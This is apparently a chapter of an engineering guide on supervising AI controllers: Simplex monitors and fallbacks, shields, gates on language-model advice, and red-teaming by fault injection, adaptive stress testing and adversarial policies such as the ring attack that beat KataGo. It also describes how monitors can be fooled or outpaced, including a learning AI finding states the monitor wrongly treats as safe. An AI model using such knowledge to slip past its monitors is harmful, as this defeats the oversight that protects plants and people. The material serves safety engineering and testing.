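The monitor must switch to the fallback before the process becomes dangerous, because a moving car takes time to stop and a hot vessel takes time to cool. *Neural Simplex Architecture* (Phan, Grosu and colleagues, 2019) bases the rule for switching on a recoverable region, which is all the states from which the fallback can keep the process safe from then on. The monitor must switch if the AI's command could take the process out of that region before the next check. If the command's exact effect is uncertain, the monitor has to allow for the worst change that could happen in that time.

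The region depends on the fallback, not on the AI. Phan and colleagues give the example of a small rover whose fallback is to brake. At speed v and maximum deceleration a, the rover needs a distance of v²/(2a) to stop. Its top speed is 0.8 metres per second and it can brake at 1.6 metres per second squared, so it needs at most 0.2 metres, plus a safety margin. Better brakes would enlarge the region and let the AI drive closer to obstacles.

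For the reactor vessel, suppose the fallback opens the cooling valve fully. The temperature can rise by at most 0.5 °C per second. The monitor checks it every 2 seconds, the cooling takes 10 seconds to stop the rise, and the probe may be wrong by 1 °C. If the monitor leaves the AI in charge at one check, the vessel can heat up for 2 seconds before the next check and for another 10 while the cooling takes effect. The highest reading at which the monitor can wait is therefore just below

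150 − 0.5 × (2 + 10) − 1 = 143 °C

The monitor has to take control from the AI when the temperature reading reaches 143 °C, because the vessel may actually be at 144 °C and could reach 150 °C by the next check.

The formula also shows which improvements are worth making. Checking four times as often would raise the threshold only to 143.75 °C, while cooling that acts in 5 seconds would raise it to 145.5 °C. A more elaborate monitor can be slower to react. Sha and colleagues describe a version in which three computers watch one another, and prove that the computers remove a faulty controller within twice the longest sampling period after its fault becomes detectable. With two-second periods, removal could take 4 seconds, and the vessel's threshold would have to drop to 142 °C.

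The monitor also needs a rule for giving control back. If the AI regained control of the vessel at 142.9 °C, the two controllers might swap control every few seconds. In the original Simplex, the rejected controller stayed off until a person turned it on again. Nesti, Salamini and colleagues (2025), in *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety*, automated the return on a real pendulum controlled by a neural network. Their monitor calculates an index that is 0 when the pole is balanced and 1 at the edge of the estimated recoverable region. The fallback takes over at 1 and keeps control until the index falls below 0.1. For the vessel, a similar rule might return control at 135 °C.

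### Unproven fallbacks and retrained controllers

Classic Simplex needs a fallback that engineers have proved safe in advance, which is feasible for a cooling valve but very hard for a group of aircraft. *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* (Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues, 2021) removes this requirement by checking each plan just before using it. The fallback builds the plan by taking the AI's proposed command and adding commands that should bring the system to a state where it can stay safe indefinitely. The monitor then simulates the whole plan. If the plan is safe, the monitor stores it and carries out the first command. If the plan is unsafe, or the check takes too long, the monitor discards it and carries out the next command from the last plan that passed.

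The safety proof is short. The system starts with a safe plan and replaces it only with another safe plan, so it always has one to follow, however badly the AI and the fallback perform. For the vessel, a safe plan might be to use the AI's valve setting for 2 seconds, then open the valve fully and leave it open.

Mehmood and colleagues tested the method on simulated F-16 fighters that started in a circle and flew towards its centre. The fallback was a neural network adapted from a collision-avoidance system designed mainly for two aircraft. In a test with three aircraft, this network alone let two of them come within 175 feet of each other, under the 500 feet that counts as a near collision. With the monitor enforcing a minimum separation of 1,500 feet, the closest approach was 1,602 feet with three aircraft and 1,500.5 feet with 15.

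Half a foot is enough in a simulation where the monitor uses the same equations as the simulated aircraft. A real monitor would have to allow for wind, sensor error and differences between the model and the aircraft. Mehmood and colleagues handled some uncertainty of this kind in a separate test with robots, by calculating every position each robot might reach. They acknowledge that the method needs an accurate model, and note that conventional control theory does too.

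Phan and colleagues' version, Neural Simplex, uses takeovers to improve the AI. While the fallback is in control, the AI keeps proposing commands, which the system does not carry out, and a training program penalises those that would have taken the system out of the recoverable region. The fallback took over in 456 of 10,000 simulated rover runs. The researchers tested the AI before and after this retraining from the same 1,000 starting points. The number of runs in which it would have triggered a switch fell from 100 to 8, and the number in which it reached its target rose from 865 to 970.

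How a monitor feeds its corrections back into training affects whether the AI learns to avoid unsafe commands. In another experiment, Phan and colleagues trained controllers for a pendulum while replacing every unrecoverable command with a safe one. This kept the training safe, but the controllers learned only from the replacements, so they got no feedback on their own mistakes. All 1,000 test runs of these controllers ended in an unrecoverable command, while controllers penalised for their own bad commands produced none.

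ISO/IEC TR 5469 does not allow the vessel's AI to learn during operation, so engineers could instead collect the rejected commands, retrain the AI offline and test the new version before installing it.

### Shields

Simplex takes away control of the whole process, whereas a shield corrects single commands and leaves the AI in charge of everything else. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues, 2017) describes two positions for the shield. It can sit before the AI and give it a list of safe actions to choose from, or sit after the AI and replace only unsafe choices. With the vessel at 142 °C, a shield might forbid any setting that leaves the cooling valve less than half open, and let the AI choose the exact setting.

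Engineers build a shield before the AI starts work. They write the safety rules in a formal language that can express conditions over time, such as "once a valve opens, it stays open for at least three seconds", and make a simplified model of how the process can respond. A program then treats the problem as a game against the process and finds every state from which the process could break the rules whatever the AI does. The shield blocks any action that leads to one of those states, so it can slow a car long before it reaches the edge of a cliff. Building the shield requires no knowledge of how the AI works, and the shield interferes only when the rules require it.

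Someone has to write the simplified model, and it has to include everything the real process might do. *Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a shield that learns the model during training. In most test environments, it allowed about as many safety violations as a shield that had the true model from the start. This is useful in a simulator, but on a real vessel, a shield that still has to learn how fast the reaction can heat up would be least reliable when the AI is new and the plant most needs protection.

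### Checking a language model's advice

Engineers are now adapting Simplex to language models. *GURU* (2026) describes a hierarchy of AI agents for engineering work in which a rules engine is the monitor and validated conventional programs are the fallback. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues, 2026) also proposes a Simplex layer at the bottom of such systems, and would not let the large general-purpose models above it control the equipment directly.

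If a language model only advises, people can check its advice before acting on it. Misra, Vyas and colleagues (2026) designed *ADMITBench* to test this. They argue that a correct diagnosis is not enough. A model might recognise that a reactor is losing its cooling and still recommend a step that relies on a faulty flow meter, breaks a plant procedure or comes too late. ADMITBench therefore turns each answer into a structured record of the proposed action and its evidence, and puts the record through five gates.

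| Gate | What the record has to show |
|---|---|
| T0 | All the required fields are present and valid |
| T1 | The evidence is available, current and consistent with the state of the plant |
| T2 | The model understands the hazard well enough to justify the action, or passes the decision upwards |
| T3 | The action is within the model's authority and follows plant procedure |
| T4 | The predicted physical consequences stay acceptable for long enough |

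An action that fails any gate gets no score, so a persuasive explanation can't make up for a dangerous valve setting. Actions that pass every gate are ranked by a weighted score, in which physical consequences count for 30%. The model can't shorten the period that T4 examines or widen its own authority by saying the situation requires it. "Verify", "hold" and "escalate" count as proper answers when the evidence is poor. The gates use written rules and simulations rather than a language model as the main judge, which avoids the errors shared between models that Gorbett and colleagues measured.

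The first release of ADMITBench, in August 2026, covers a cooled reactor much like the running example and a distillation column. In one of the column cases, the model lacks the authority to act and has to escalate. The check is carefully designed, but Misra and colleagues have not yet published scores for any language model, so there is no evidence of how many bad recommendations it catches. The same project wrote both plant profiles, and the test has no hidden cases to show whether a model has merely learned the published ones. ADMITBench also has no fallback controller, so a plant that wanted to use the gates live would need to decide what happens after a rejection.

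### PACMAN on the DIII-D tokamak

PACMAN, the control framework at the DIII-D fusion machine, is an example of checks around an AI on a large working system. *Enabling Integrated AI Control on DIII-D* describes four blocks through which information flows in one direction: inputs, models, controllers and outputs.

The input block checks for bad measurements. For instance, it confirms that the calculation of the plasma's shape has converged, that temperatures are above zero and that the latest reading isn't too old. If an essential measurement is missing or wrong, the model that depends on it does not run in that cycle, and its controller sends no command. A learned model will usually produce an answer even from nonsense inputs, so this simple rule probably prevents many strange commands.

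In PACMAN, the models cannot exchange data with one another, and neither can the controllers. Two controllers that need to cooperate must be combined into one. This separation is mainly for speed, because separate parts can later run in parallel, but it also makes it clearer where a fault started. Controllers can still send conflicting commands. *Assured AI-Native Network Control Loops* (Belter and Głąbowski, 2026) describes the same problem in telephone networks, where one controller may use more resources to speed up traffic while another cuts them to save energy, though each decision is reasonable on its own. When two PACMAN controllers conflict, the output block sends neither command and informs the operators. It also keeps every command between a fixed minimum and maximum.

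Even then, PACMAN only sends requests to mid-level programs and doesn't operate the hardware itself. These programs can reject a request, for example if the total beam power would exceed a configured limit. Lower-level programs work out the actual voltages. The designers compare this to the control room, where an operator may tell a visiting scientist that the machine can't produce the plasma they want.

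At least nine experiments have used the framework, and the paper describes five of them:

| Purpose | What the AI could change | Time to run the model |
|---|---|---|
| Hold the plasma's pressure on target and create internal barriers that keep heat in | Power of the particle beams and microwaves | 0.8 ms |
| Predict and avoid tearing modes, which disrupt the magnetic field that holds the plasma | Angle of the microwave mirrors | 0.6 ms |
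| Predict sudden bursts from the plasma's edge | Nothing directly; a separate controller received the prediction | 0.2 ms |
| Detect and suppress waves driven by fast particles | Beam power | 0.65 ms |
| Shape the plasma's density and rotation | Beam power and torque, microwave power and gas | 15 ms |

Only the pressure experiment left the choice of command entirely to a learned controller. In the tearing-mode experiment, the AI estimated a probability and a simple rule used it to choose the command. Above 10%, one microwave source turned towards the place where the instability would form, and above 20% a second one did too. The team also smoothed the estimate so that one bad reading would not move the mirrors.

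These experiments show that the framework can run very different models fast enough to control a plasma. They are weaker evidence about the checks, because the paper does not report how often a check blocked a command or whether it was right to do so. The designers say PACMAN is too slow for instabilities that develop in less than a millisecond, and they call its handling of conflicts naive. They also acknowledge that "sometimes inaction can potentially be more dangerous than a bad action". The main difference from Simplex is that PACMAN has no fallback controller within the framework to take over when it rejects an AI, although the designers suggest adding a programmed shutdown of the plasma later.

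### How a monitor goes wrong

*Certifiable State Integrity Should Be Built from Local Validity, Not Global Scale*, a 2026 position paper, states that before engineers rely on a Simplex design, they must examine the sensors, power, processors and timing that its parts share. They must also show that the monitor detects hazards early enough and that the fallback can keep the system safe. Any of these can fail on the vessel even when the monitor's software works as written.

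| Change at the vessel | Correct switching temperature | Highest temperature if the monitor still switches at 143 °C |
|---|---|---|
| None | 143 °C | 150 °C |
| The monitor checks every 4 seconds because its computer is busy | 142 °C | 151 °C |
| The probe reads up to 3 °C too low | 141 °C | 152 °C |
| Scale in the pipes delays the cooling to 16 seconds | 140 °C | 153 °C |
| A new feedstock heats up at 1 °C per second | 137 °C | 156 °C |

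Together, the four changes would let the vessel reach 166 °C. This is higher than the sum of the separate overshoots would suggest, because faster heating raises the temperature more during each second of delay.

Late switching is easy to overlook because timing margins can be small. On Nesti and colleagues' pendulum, the slowest control cycle took 3.98 of the 4 milliseconds available. Partly to save computing time, their monitor checked only the pendulum's present state and skipped the part of the switching rule that predicts the next one. They judged this acceptable because their estimate of the recoverable region was cautious and late switching never occurred in their experiments, but they warn that other designs should account for it.

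A stuck probe can disable the monitor and give the AI wrong readings at the same time. The solution to this common-cause failure is again a separate sensor, which is harder to arrange when the monitor has to recognise objects. Nesti and colleagues also tested a rover whose monitor used a laser scanner rather than the camera, because distances from camera images are less reliable. But the neural network steered by the same laser scanner, so a fault in the scanner could have given both of them wrong readings.

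Outdated models are a particular problem for learned controllers, because the changes that make the AI less accurate can also invalidate the monitor's calculation. Scale in the cooling pipes exposes the AI to conditions it never trained on, and also means that a fallback triggered at 143 °C starts too late. The monitor is then least reliable when the AI most needs supervision. Engineers can guard against this by regularly measuring how long the cooling takes to act and recalculating the threshold.

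A threshold can also be too cautious. If the vessel normally runs at 138 °C and engineers set the switch at 137 °C in case of an unusual feedstock, the AI will hardly ever be in control. Nesti and colleagues made the rover's safety zones smaller at the sides because larger ones would have caused many needless stops in a corridor two metres wide. Some monitors also chatter, switching or correcting commands in rapid succession. Needless takeovers waste production and wear out valves, and operators learn to ignore the monitor or turn it off. A monitor that allows for the actual conditions can interfere less. In the F-16 simulations with four aircraft, the original collision-avoidance system kept them at least 5,342 feet apart, while Black-Box Simplex let them pass at 1,600 feet and stay much closer to their intended routes.

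### When the fallback does the harm

On 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless taxi operated by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The taxi braked but hit her and stopped. It then began to pull over with her underneath, and dragged her about 20 feet (6 metres). She survived with serious injuries. Cruise's lawyers hired engineers at the consultancy Exponent to investigate. They found that the software had misclassified the crash as a side collision, and that it was programmed to move out of traffic after a collision of that kind.

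A fallback is safe only from certain states. Pulling over is usually sensible, since a car standing in a traffic lane can cause another crash, and Mehmood and colleagues had used steering to the side of the road and stopping as their example of a safe plan for an autonomous car. But pulling over is not safe when a person is under the car. The taxi had already stopped, and it would not have dragged her if it had stayed where it was.

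In November 2023, Cruise recalled 950 vehicles to change their software so that they would remain stationary after a crash like this one. That fixed one case, but fallbacks in general need their own test of whether they can handle the situation, and a more passive option for when the sensor data isn't enough to decide. Sometimes there is no good passive option. For example, Phan and colleagues also simulated an artificial pancreas, which gives insulin to people with diabetes. Its fallback turns off the pump, but this can't remove insulin that the patient has already received, so the monitor has to act before the overdose.

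The vessel's fallback, full cooling, can also be dangerous. Cooling slows the reaction, so unreacted material builds up if fresh feed keeps flowing in. When the vessel warms again, that material can react all at once and release more heat than the cooling can remove. The fallback should therefore shut off the feed when it opens the cooling valve, and engineers should test both actions together.

### Takeovers as an early warning

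Every takeover is a small failure of the AI, the process or the monitor, usually without an accident. Takeovers should also be much more common than demands on the trip, so they show a change sooner. Suppose the vessel's monitor has taken over about four times a month since the AI entered service. If takeovers occur independently, ten or more in a month would happen by chance less than 1% of the time. That many would be a good reason to investigate, even if the trip has not acted for a year.

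In a normal run, the rover's neural network drove at up to 1 metre per second and the monitor never had to limit its speed. Nesti and colleagues then simulated an attack that doubled the network's speed commands. The rover still reached the end of the corridor without a safety stop, so a test that recorded only success would have missed the change. But the monitor had limited the rover's speed in both bends and on a straight section where it had begun to weave towards the walls. Nesti and colleagues think it weaved because the network had never driven at such speeds.

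Engineers need more than a count of takeovers to work out what went wrong, so for each one the log should include the sensor readings, the AI's proposed command, the fallback's response, and the versions of the model and the threshold in use. They can then see whether the takeovers began after a software update, occur with one feedstock or come from a noisy probe. Recording the highest temperature in each batch also helps them spot a worsening problem before any takeover happens, such as a vessel that used to peak at 139 °C and now often reaches 142 °C. Engineers can later use the same records in replay tests.

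A falling count is harder to interpret than a rising one. The AI may have improved, but the probe may also have begun to read too low, or someone may have raised the threshold to avoid interruptions. An AI that keeps learning with the monitor in place might also find states that the monitor wrongly classifies as safe. Engineers should compare the probe with a second instrument and check that the threshold is still 143 °C before they credit the AI with an improvement.

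## Red-teaming an AI controller

A red team looks for dangerous conditions that a log of takeovers misses because they have not yet occurred at the plant.

### One exercise from start to finish

The team starts by choosing a specific loss to cause, so that it can tell when it has succeeded. "Make the AI misbehave" is too vague for this. On the reactor vessel, the loss might be a temperature of 150 °C, or a spoiled batch if the owners care about that too. If the team tricks the controller into an odd valve setting that hardly changes the temperature, the result is worth understanding but is not a hazard.

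The team then decides what its imagined adversary can see and change. An adversary that represents bad luck can warm the feed, add noise to the probe or slow the valve, but only within physical limits. One that represents an intruder might also send false readings, and might have a copy of the controller to practise on. With white-box access, the adversary can read the model's internal numbers, while with black-box access it can only watch what the model does. Keeping the model secret gives limited protection, because an intruder could practise on a substitute. *On the Tension Between Optimality and Adversarial Robustness in Policy Optimization* (2025) reviews attacks on reinforcement-learning agents, including experiments in which false inputs that fooled one network also fooled networks with a different structure.

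The test rig may be a simulator, or real control equipment wired to a simulated vessel. It should record everything the takeover log records, plus the random numbers used in each run, so that engineers can repeat a failure exactly. The team also has to decide whether to leave the monitor and the emergency trip on. Leaving them on shows whether the whole plant can handle the test conditions, while turning them off shows which conditions would make the AI depend on them. Running the tests both ways is easy in a simulator.

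After the search, engineers triage the failures. They repeat each one, check that it isn't a quirk of the simulator, and group failures with the same cause. One slow valve may have caused a thousand overheated runs. The engineers then judge how likely and how harmful each group is, and choose a repair. They might retrain the controller or narrow its operating range, but a faster valve could fix a problem that retraining would not.

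In the retest, the team repeats the old attacks on the repaired controller and also runs a fresh search. *Probing and Enhancing the Robustness of GNN-based QEC Decoders with Reinforcement Learning* (2025) shows why the fresh search matters, using a neural network that works out which errors have occurred in a quantum computer. A reinforcement-learning adversary found a weak spot, and retraining the network cut the successful attacks there by 96%, from 36,610 to 1,339, but lowered ordinary accuracy by about 1.5 percentage points. Repeating only the old attack would have made the repair look almost complete, but a new adversary trained from scratch found a different weak spot, which accounted for most of its successes.

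Retests should include old attacks, because faults can come back. *Program-Level Adversarial Co-Adaptive Self-Play for Robotic Security* (2026) describes two studies of robot software, each with eight generations of attack and defence. Some failures recurred in these studies, and the paper argues for testing new versions against earlier opponents as well as the latest one.

Companies already sell this kind of exercise to industry. One is DNV, a risk-management firm, whose *AI ‘red-teaming’ for critical infrastructure industries* outlines a similar sequence and suggests targets such as the AI that balances load on a power grid or steers an autonomous ship around obstacles. DNV writes that such exercises have uncovered critical weaknesses, but gives no cases or figures.

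### From a rough simulator to the plant

Under the joint guidance from CISA and its partners, an AI system moves from test equipment to hardware in the loop and then to production. With hardware in the loop, real control equipment exchanges signals with a simulated process. The first tests can be low-fidelity ones, which imitate the plant only roughly but are quick to run and change. Virtual controllers, which are software copies of the plant's control equipment, can speed up testing when the physical effects don't matter.

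The agencies say the AI should go into production only after "sufficient testing", which they don't define, and they treat production as a further stage of testing. They tell operators to check for delays and for problems between the AI and existing equipment, and to ask vendors what their tests covered, including which operating-system versions the tests depended on.

For the vessel, each stage could expose problems that the previous one had hidden:

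| Stage | What is real | A problem the team might find |
|---|---|---|
| Rough simulator | The learned controller | It closes the valve when the feed temperature swings quickly |
| Detailed simulator with virtual controllers | The control software too | After a restart, it acts on an old temperature reading |
| Hardware in the loop | The control equipment, and perhaps the valve | The valve takes three seconds longer to open than the simulator assumed |
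| Production, under close supervision | Everything | Scale in the pipes makes the cooling weaker than on the rig |

Testing in the simulator before moving to hardware also saves time. Suppose the team wants 10,000 runs, each covering 20 minutes at the vessel. On real hardware, which runs in real time, these would take 139 days. A simulator that runs a thousand times faster would take less than four hours. The team can search for failures in the simulator and then try to reproduce the worst few dozen on hardware. If a failure doesn't recur there, the engineers need to find out whether it was an artefact of the simulator or a real failure that the hardware is masking.

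### Injecting faults

The simplest way to search is fault injection, in which engineers list possible faults, introduce them and watch what happens. On the vessel's rig, they might freeze the temperature reading at 135 °C, delay the valve, drop every third message or restart the controller in the middle of a batch. They can also inject software faults, such as the doubled speed commands that Nesti and colleagues sent to their rover. The same tests check the monitor, which should respond to a frozen probe by switching to the fallback or at least raising an alarm.

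Fault injection is easy to repeat and explain, but there are soon too many combinations of faults to test. With 12 possible faults and 20 moments at which each could begin, there are 240 runs for single faults, 26,400 for pairs and 1.76 million for sets of three, even before anyone varies how severe each fault is. Accidents often need several things to go wrong together. Engineers can test every fault on its own and perhaps every pair, but they have to choose which larger combinations to test.

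Fault injection can also be used to train and score an AI. RTE, the company that runs France's high-voltage grid, has organised competitions called Learning to Run a Power Network (L2RPN), in which AI agents operate a simulated grid. An agent can reconnect lines, change how they connect at substations and adjust the output of power stations. A line that carries too much current for too long disconnects, and its load moves to other lines, which may overload in turn until the grid blacks out. In the robustness track of the 2020 competition, agents had to keep the power on while an opponent disconnected important lines at unpredictable times, roughly once a day, and kept each one out of service for several hours.

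The opponent followed a random rule and did not learn from the agents' mistakes, so it was more like bad weather than sabotage. Random losses are a reasonable minimum test, since grid operators normally plan for the loss of any single line, but an agent that survives them may not survive carefully chosen ones. *When Actions Disappear* (2026) measured the difference in small games, mainly versions of poker, by removing some of the moves available to trained agents. In one family of poker games, a learned choice of which moves to remove did 2.2 times as much damage as a random choice when the game had 50 states, and 4.8 times as much when it had 5,531. The agents did not recover with further training. These results don't show how large the difference would be on a power grid, which is far more complex than either game.

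### People as adversaries

In a simple human exercise, an operator, a process engineer and a security specialist sit down with the plant's drawings and ask how they would cause the loss. In a more realistic version, colleagues introduce faults on a training simulator while a crew tries to run the plant. Security specialists can also try to break into a copy of the network.

People can find routes to an accident that nobody put into the simulator. An operator might mention that the night shift silences a vessel's high-temperature alarm during start-up because it always sounds then. An engineer might know that the AI has permission to change alarm limits. With the alarm silenced and its limits open to change by the AI, the crew would have no warning when the temperature changes fastest. A program that varies only feed temperatures and valve delays could miss this combination however long it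 ran.

Red-teaming by hand is expensive, since a team may manage only a dozen scenarios in a day. The results also depend on luck, and two teams may find quite different problems. It helps to turn each successful attack into a scripted test as soon as possible, so that a program can repeat it after every update without the specialist.

### Adaptive stress testing

An automated search can handle combinations that are too numerous to list. *Adaptive Stress Testing* (Lee, Mengshoel and colleagues, 2018) treats the search as a reinforcement-learning problem. At every step of a simulation, a learning program called the tester chooses disturbances, such as gusts of wind or the movements of other vehicles. Its reward depends on what happens to the system under test, and over many runs it learns which disturbances lead to failure.

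A tester that cared only about failure would find useless ones. Another car can always swerve into a driver's lane at the last moment, and no driver could avoid that collision. Lee and colleagues therefore look for the most likely way to reach a failure. If s is the state of the simulator, x is the disturbance the tester chooses and p(x | s) is how probable that disturbance is in that state, the reward R(s, x) is:

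- R_E, a fixed bonus, if the run has ended in a failure
- −d, if the run has ended without a failure, where d measures how far the system was from one
- log p(x | s), at every step before the end

The tester tries to make the total as large as possible. The bonus rewards it for reaching a failure. Nearly all of its early runs will end safely, so it uses the penalty d to judge whether it is getting closer to failure. The logarithms reward it for choosing likely disturbances. Adding logarithms is equivalent to multiplying probabilities, so the failure with the highest sum is the one with the most probable sequence of disturbances.

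Suppose a run on the vessel lasts ten steps. At each step, conditions are ordinary with probability 0.9, the feed is unusually warm with probability 0.09, and the cooling water cuts out with probability 0.01. Let d be the number of degrees between the highest temperature in the run and 150 °C, and let the bonus be 100.

| Disturbances in the run | Highest temperature | Sum of logarithms | Reward at the end | Total |
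|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 138 °C | −1.1 | −12 | −13.1 |
| Warm feed for three steps | 147 °C | −8.0 | −3 | −11.0 |
| Warm feed for six steps | 150 °C | −14.9 | +100 | 85.1 |
| No cooling water for four steps | 150 °C | −19.1 | +100 | 80.9 |

The second run scores better than the first because it came closer to failure, so the tester tries more warm feed. The last two runs both overheat the vessel, but the one with warm feed is about 65 times as probable as the other, so the tester would report it first.

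The result depends on the simulator's probabilities. The method assumes that disturbances at different steps are independent, apart from what the current state explains, but a real pump that stops will probably stay stopped. If the simulator treats four steps without water as four independent events, it will make the failure seem far less likely than it is. Engineers can fix this by including the pump's condition in the state. The reward also doesn't depend on how severe a failure is, so once the vessel passes 150 °C, reaching 200 °C adds no more reward than reaching 151 °C.

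### Near-collisions in ACAS X

Lee and colleagues used the method on prototypes of ACAS X, a system that warns pilots of an approaching aircraft and tells them to climb or descend. The US Federal Aviation Administration was developing it to replace an older system, TCAS. ACAS X only advises pilots, but the testers faced the same difficulty as with a neural network, because they could not see the compiled program's internal state.

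They avoided this problem by letting the tester choose seeds, the numbers that start a simulator's random-number generator. A seed fixes every random event in a step, so the same list of seeds always reproduces the same encounter. The tester chose the seeds using Monte Carlo tree search, which tried a sequence, scored it, and returned more often to beginnings that had scored well, while still sometimes exploring ones it had rarely tried.

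A failure was a near mid-air collision, meaning two aircraft came within 500 feet horizontally and 100 feet vertically. The simulated pilots always obeyed, five seconds after the first instruction and three seconds after later ones. The tester controlled how they flew when they were not following an instruction.

With two aircraft, the tester found near-collisions from 18 of 100 starting positions. Ordinary random simulation with the same computing time found none. Many of the near-collisions involved a combination of factors. In one, two aircraft turned towards each other and crossed in altitude during the five-second delay. By the time one pilot began to climb as instructed, that aircraft was underneath the other, and the change of instruction came too late.

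In one group of these cases, an aircraft suddenly climbed or dived towards another just as they were about to pass. Triage showed that such encounters should be even rarer in reality than in the simulator, which left out the earlier traffic alerts that would have warned the pilots. The designers could have made ACAS X intervene sooner, but it would then have given more needless warnings.

The three-aircraft tests found near-collisions from 25 of 100 starting positions, and some of these revealed a flaw in the design. Each pair of aircraft coordinates which one will climb and which will descend. If one of the three receives conflicting messages, it stays level while the others go around it. In rare cases all three receive conflicting messages, and none gets out of the way. The ACAS X developers already knew about this problem, which also affected TCAS, and the teams developing both systems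 were working on it.

Lee and colleagues also ran two simulators side by side and rewarded the tester when one system failed and the other did not. From 2,700 starting positions, the search found 28 near-collisions that occurred only with ACAS X and 39 that occurred only with TCAS. Some of the ACAS X failures occurred because it tends to warn later than TCAS, which avoids unnecessary alerts but leaves less time when aircraft climb or descend quickly. Engineers could test an update to the vessel's AI controller in the same way, by running the old and new versions in the two simulators and searching directly for conditions that only the new one handles badly.

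### Go programs with a blind spot

ACAS X was a mature system, and its remaining failures were mostly rare and complicated. More worryingly, a program that plays the board game Go far better than any human lost to a very weak opponent. Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, trained an adversary against KataGo, a leading open-source program. KataGo did not learn during the contest, while the adversary could play it repeatedly and query its network for its response to any position. The adversary won more than 97% of games.

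Amateurs could easily beat the adversary, but it beat KataGo by leading it into forming a large ring of stones, which KataGo then failed to defend because it did not recognise that the ring was in danger. Human experts learned to do the same without a computer's help, and the method also worked against other superhuman programs. KataGo had learned by playing against copies of itself, which presumably had the same weakness and did not exploit it.

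KataGo's developer added positions like these to its training in December 2022, and the original adversary stopped winning. *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, 2024) then tested this defence and two others against newly trained adversaries. The second defence alternated nine rounds of attack and retraining. The third replaced KataGo's type of neural network with a vision transformer, in case the old type was the cause of the weakness. The table gives the amount of search in "visits", the number of positions the defender examined before each move. About 64 visits are enough for KataGo to play at a superhuman level.

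| Defended program | New attack | Visits | Games the attacker won |
|---|---|---|---|
| KataGo, December 2023 | Gets KataGo to give away two stones | 512 | 91% |
| KataGo, May 2024 | A larger ring | 65,536 | 56% |
| After nine rounds of retraining | The last attacker in the series | 65,536 | 42% |
| After nine rounds of retraining | An attacker trained separately | 512 | 81% |
| Vision transformer | An adapted ring attack | 65,536 | 78% |

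The attack in the first row took only 6% as much computing as KataGo's own training, and the separately trained attacker took less than 5% as much as its defender's. Retraining made every known attack much weaker, and the separately trained attacker's win rate fell to 4% when the defender examined 4,096 positions. But only the attack in the first row was a new kind. The others were variations on the ring, which people can defend against after a short explanation. The networks had apparently learned to handle particular rings but not what makes a ring dangerous.

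In the nine-round experiment, finding attacks took 18 times as much computing as training against them. A company that budgets for retraining but not for the search is therefore likely to run out of attacks to train against while its controller still has many weaknesses.

Tseng and colleagues argue that other systems will be harder to defend, because Go has a limited set of legal moves and its programs are already far stronger than people. This is plausible for systems that face an intelligent attacker. It is less clear for the reactor vessel, where feed temperatures can change only so fast and are not chosen to exploit the controller. The vessel also has a trip and a relief valve to protect it when the controller makes a bad mistake, while a Go program has no such protection. Even so, a controller's good record in ordinary operation may not reveal a serious weakness, just as KataGo's results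 in ordinary games did not reveal its weakness to the ring. *Unsound Search with Policy and Value Networks in Legends of Code and Magic* (2026) found a similar gap in a card game. Agents that were closely matched against each other were 28 points apart against an opponent trained to beat them, although the paper tested each defence only once.

Later work on Go has reduced the weakness without removing it. *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games* reports that a network combining two designs, one of which takes in the whole board at once, defended better against the ring attack than a conventional network. In Go Magic's *David Wu on Building KataGo, the Limits of Go AI*, KataGo's creator still lists circular groups as difficult for Go programs. KataGo's volunteers have continued training it, and in April 2026 they began using a stronger network than those in the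 table. The published win rates therefore don't show how the newer network would do against old or new attacks.

*受让两子，世界排名第一韩国棋手赢了AI* (观察者网, 2026), a Chinese news report, describes how the top-ranked human player, Shin Jin-seo, beat KataGo by two games to one in July 2026. Shin started each game with a two-stone advantage, and KataGo had at most 20 seconds for each move. In the deciding game, Shin avoided fights and protected the early lead. The match is a different kind of evidence from the ring attack, which lets much weaker players win without a head start.

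### When the test does the damage

The NIST guide to operational technology describes several cases in which a test caused harm. In one, testers ran a ping sweep, which sends a short message to every address on a network to see which devices respond. The network controlled robotic arms about nine feet (3 metres) long, and one arm, whose controller had been on standby, suddenly swung through 180 degrees. In another case, a ping sweep meant only to list the devices at a chip factory made a control system hang and destroyed $50,000 worth of silicon wafers. In a third, consultants hired to test the security of a gas company's office network strayed into a part connected to the pipeline controls. The control system locked up, and the company couldn't send gas through its pipelines for four hours.

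None of these tests involved AI, and two of them weren't attacks. A ping sweep is routine on an office network, but some industrial devices malfunction when they receive unexpected messages, and a device that crashes may be holding a valve or a robotic arm in place. Running an automated search for failures on live equipment would be much more dangerous, because the search is rewarded for causing accidents.

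The main precaution is to give the rig no route to the plant. CISA and its partners recommend pushing data out of the operational network so that outside systems never need standing access to that network, and a red team can receive its data the same way. The rig should have passwords that don't work at the plant, and its outputs should go to dummy equipment. If the team needs a real valve, it can pump water through the valve instead of reactants, with a person at an emergency stop. A rig for an AI agent also needs to be cut off from the internet, because the agent might otherwise act on real systems unrelated to the test.

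Engineers can answer some questions, such as how quickly the vessel's cooling works, only by testing the real vessel. They can run these tests during a planned shutdown, checking the safety trip first and making one small change at a time. Afterwards, someone has to remove every false signal and bypass.

Plant data and the red team's results also need protection. The agencies warn operators not to expose production data in test environments, and note that attackers could use a central store of plant data to plan more damaging attacks. The red team's results are probably more useful to an intruder than anything else on the site, because they list tested ways to overheat the vessel.

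### What a red team can miss

A search covers only the disturbances it is allowed to try. If the simulator can't model a blocked feed pipe, the tester will never discover what one does. And when the search on ACAS X found no near-collision from a starting position, Lee and colleagues couldn't tell whether none was possible or the tester had missed one.

Automated adversaries also tend to repeat the same kind of attack. Once an adversary has found a way to win, it gets no reward for finding another, which may be why so many of the attacks on Go programs involved rings of stones. *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (2025) describes MADRID, a search method that collects many different situations in which an agent does badly, without first training an adversary. A varied collection is more useful to engineers fixing the agent because they can see which failures share a cause, though it still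 can't show that there are no other failures.

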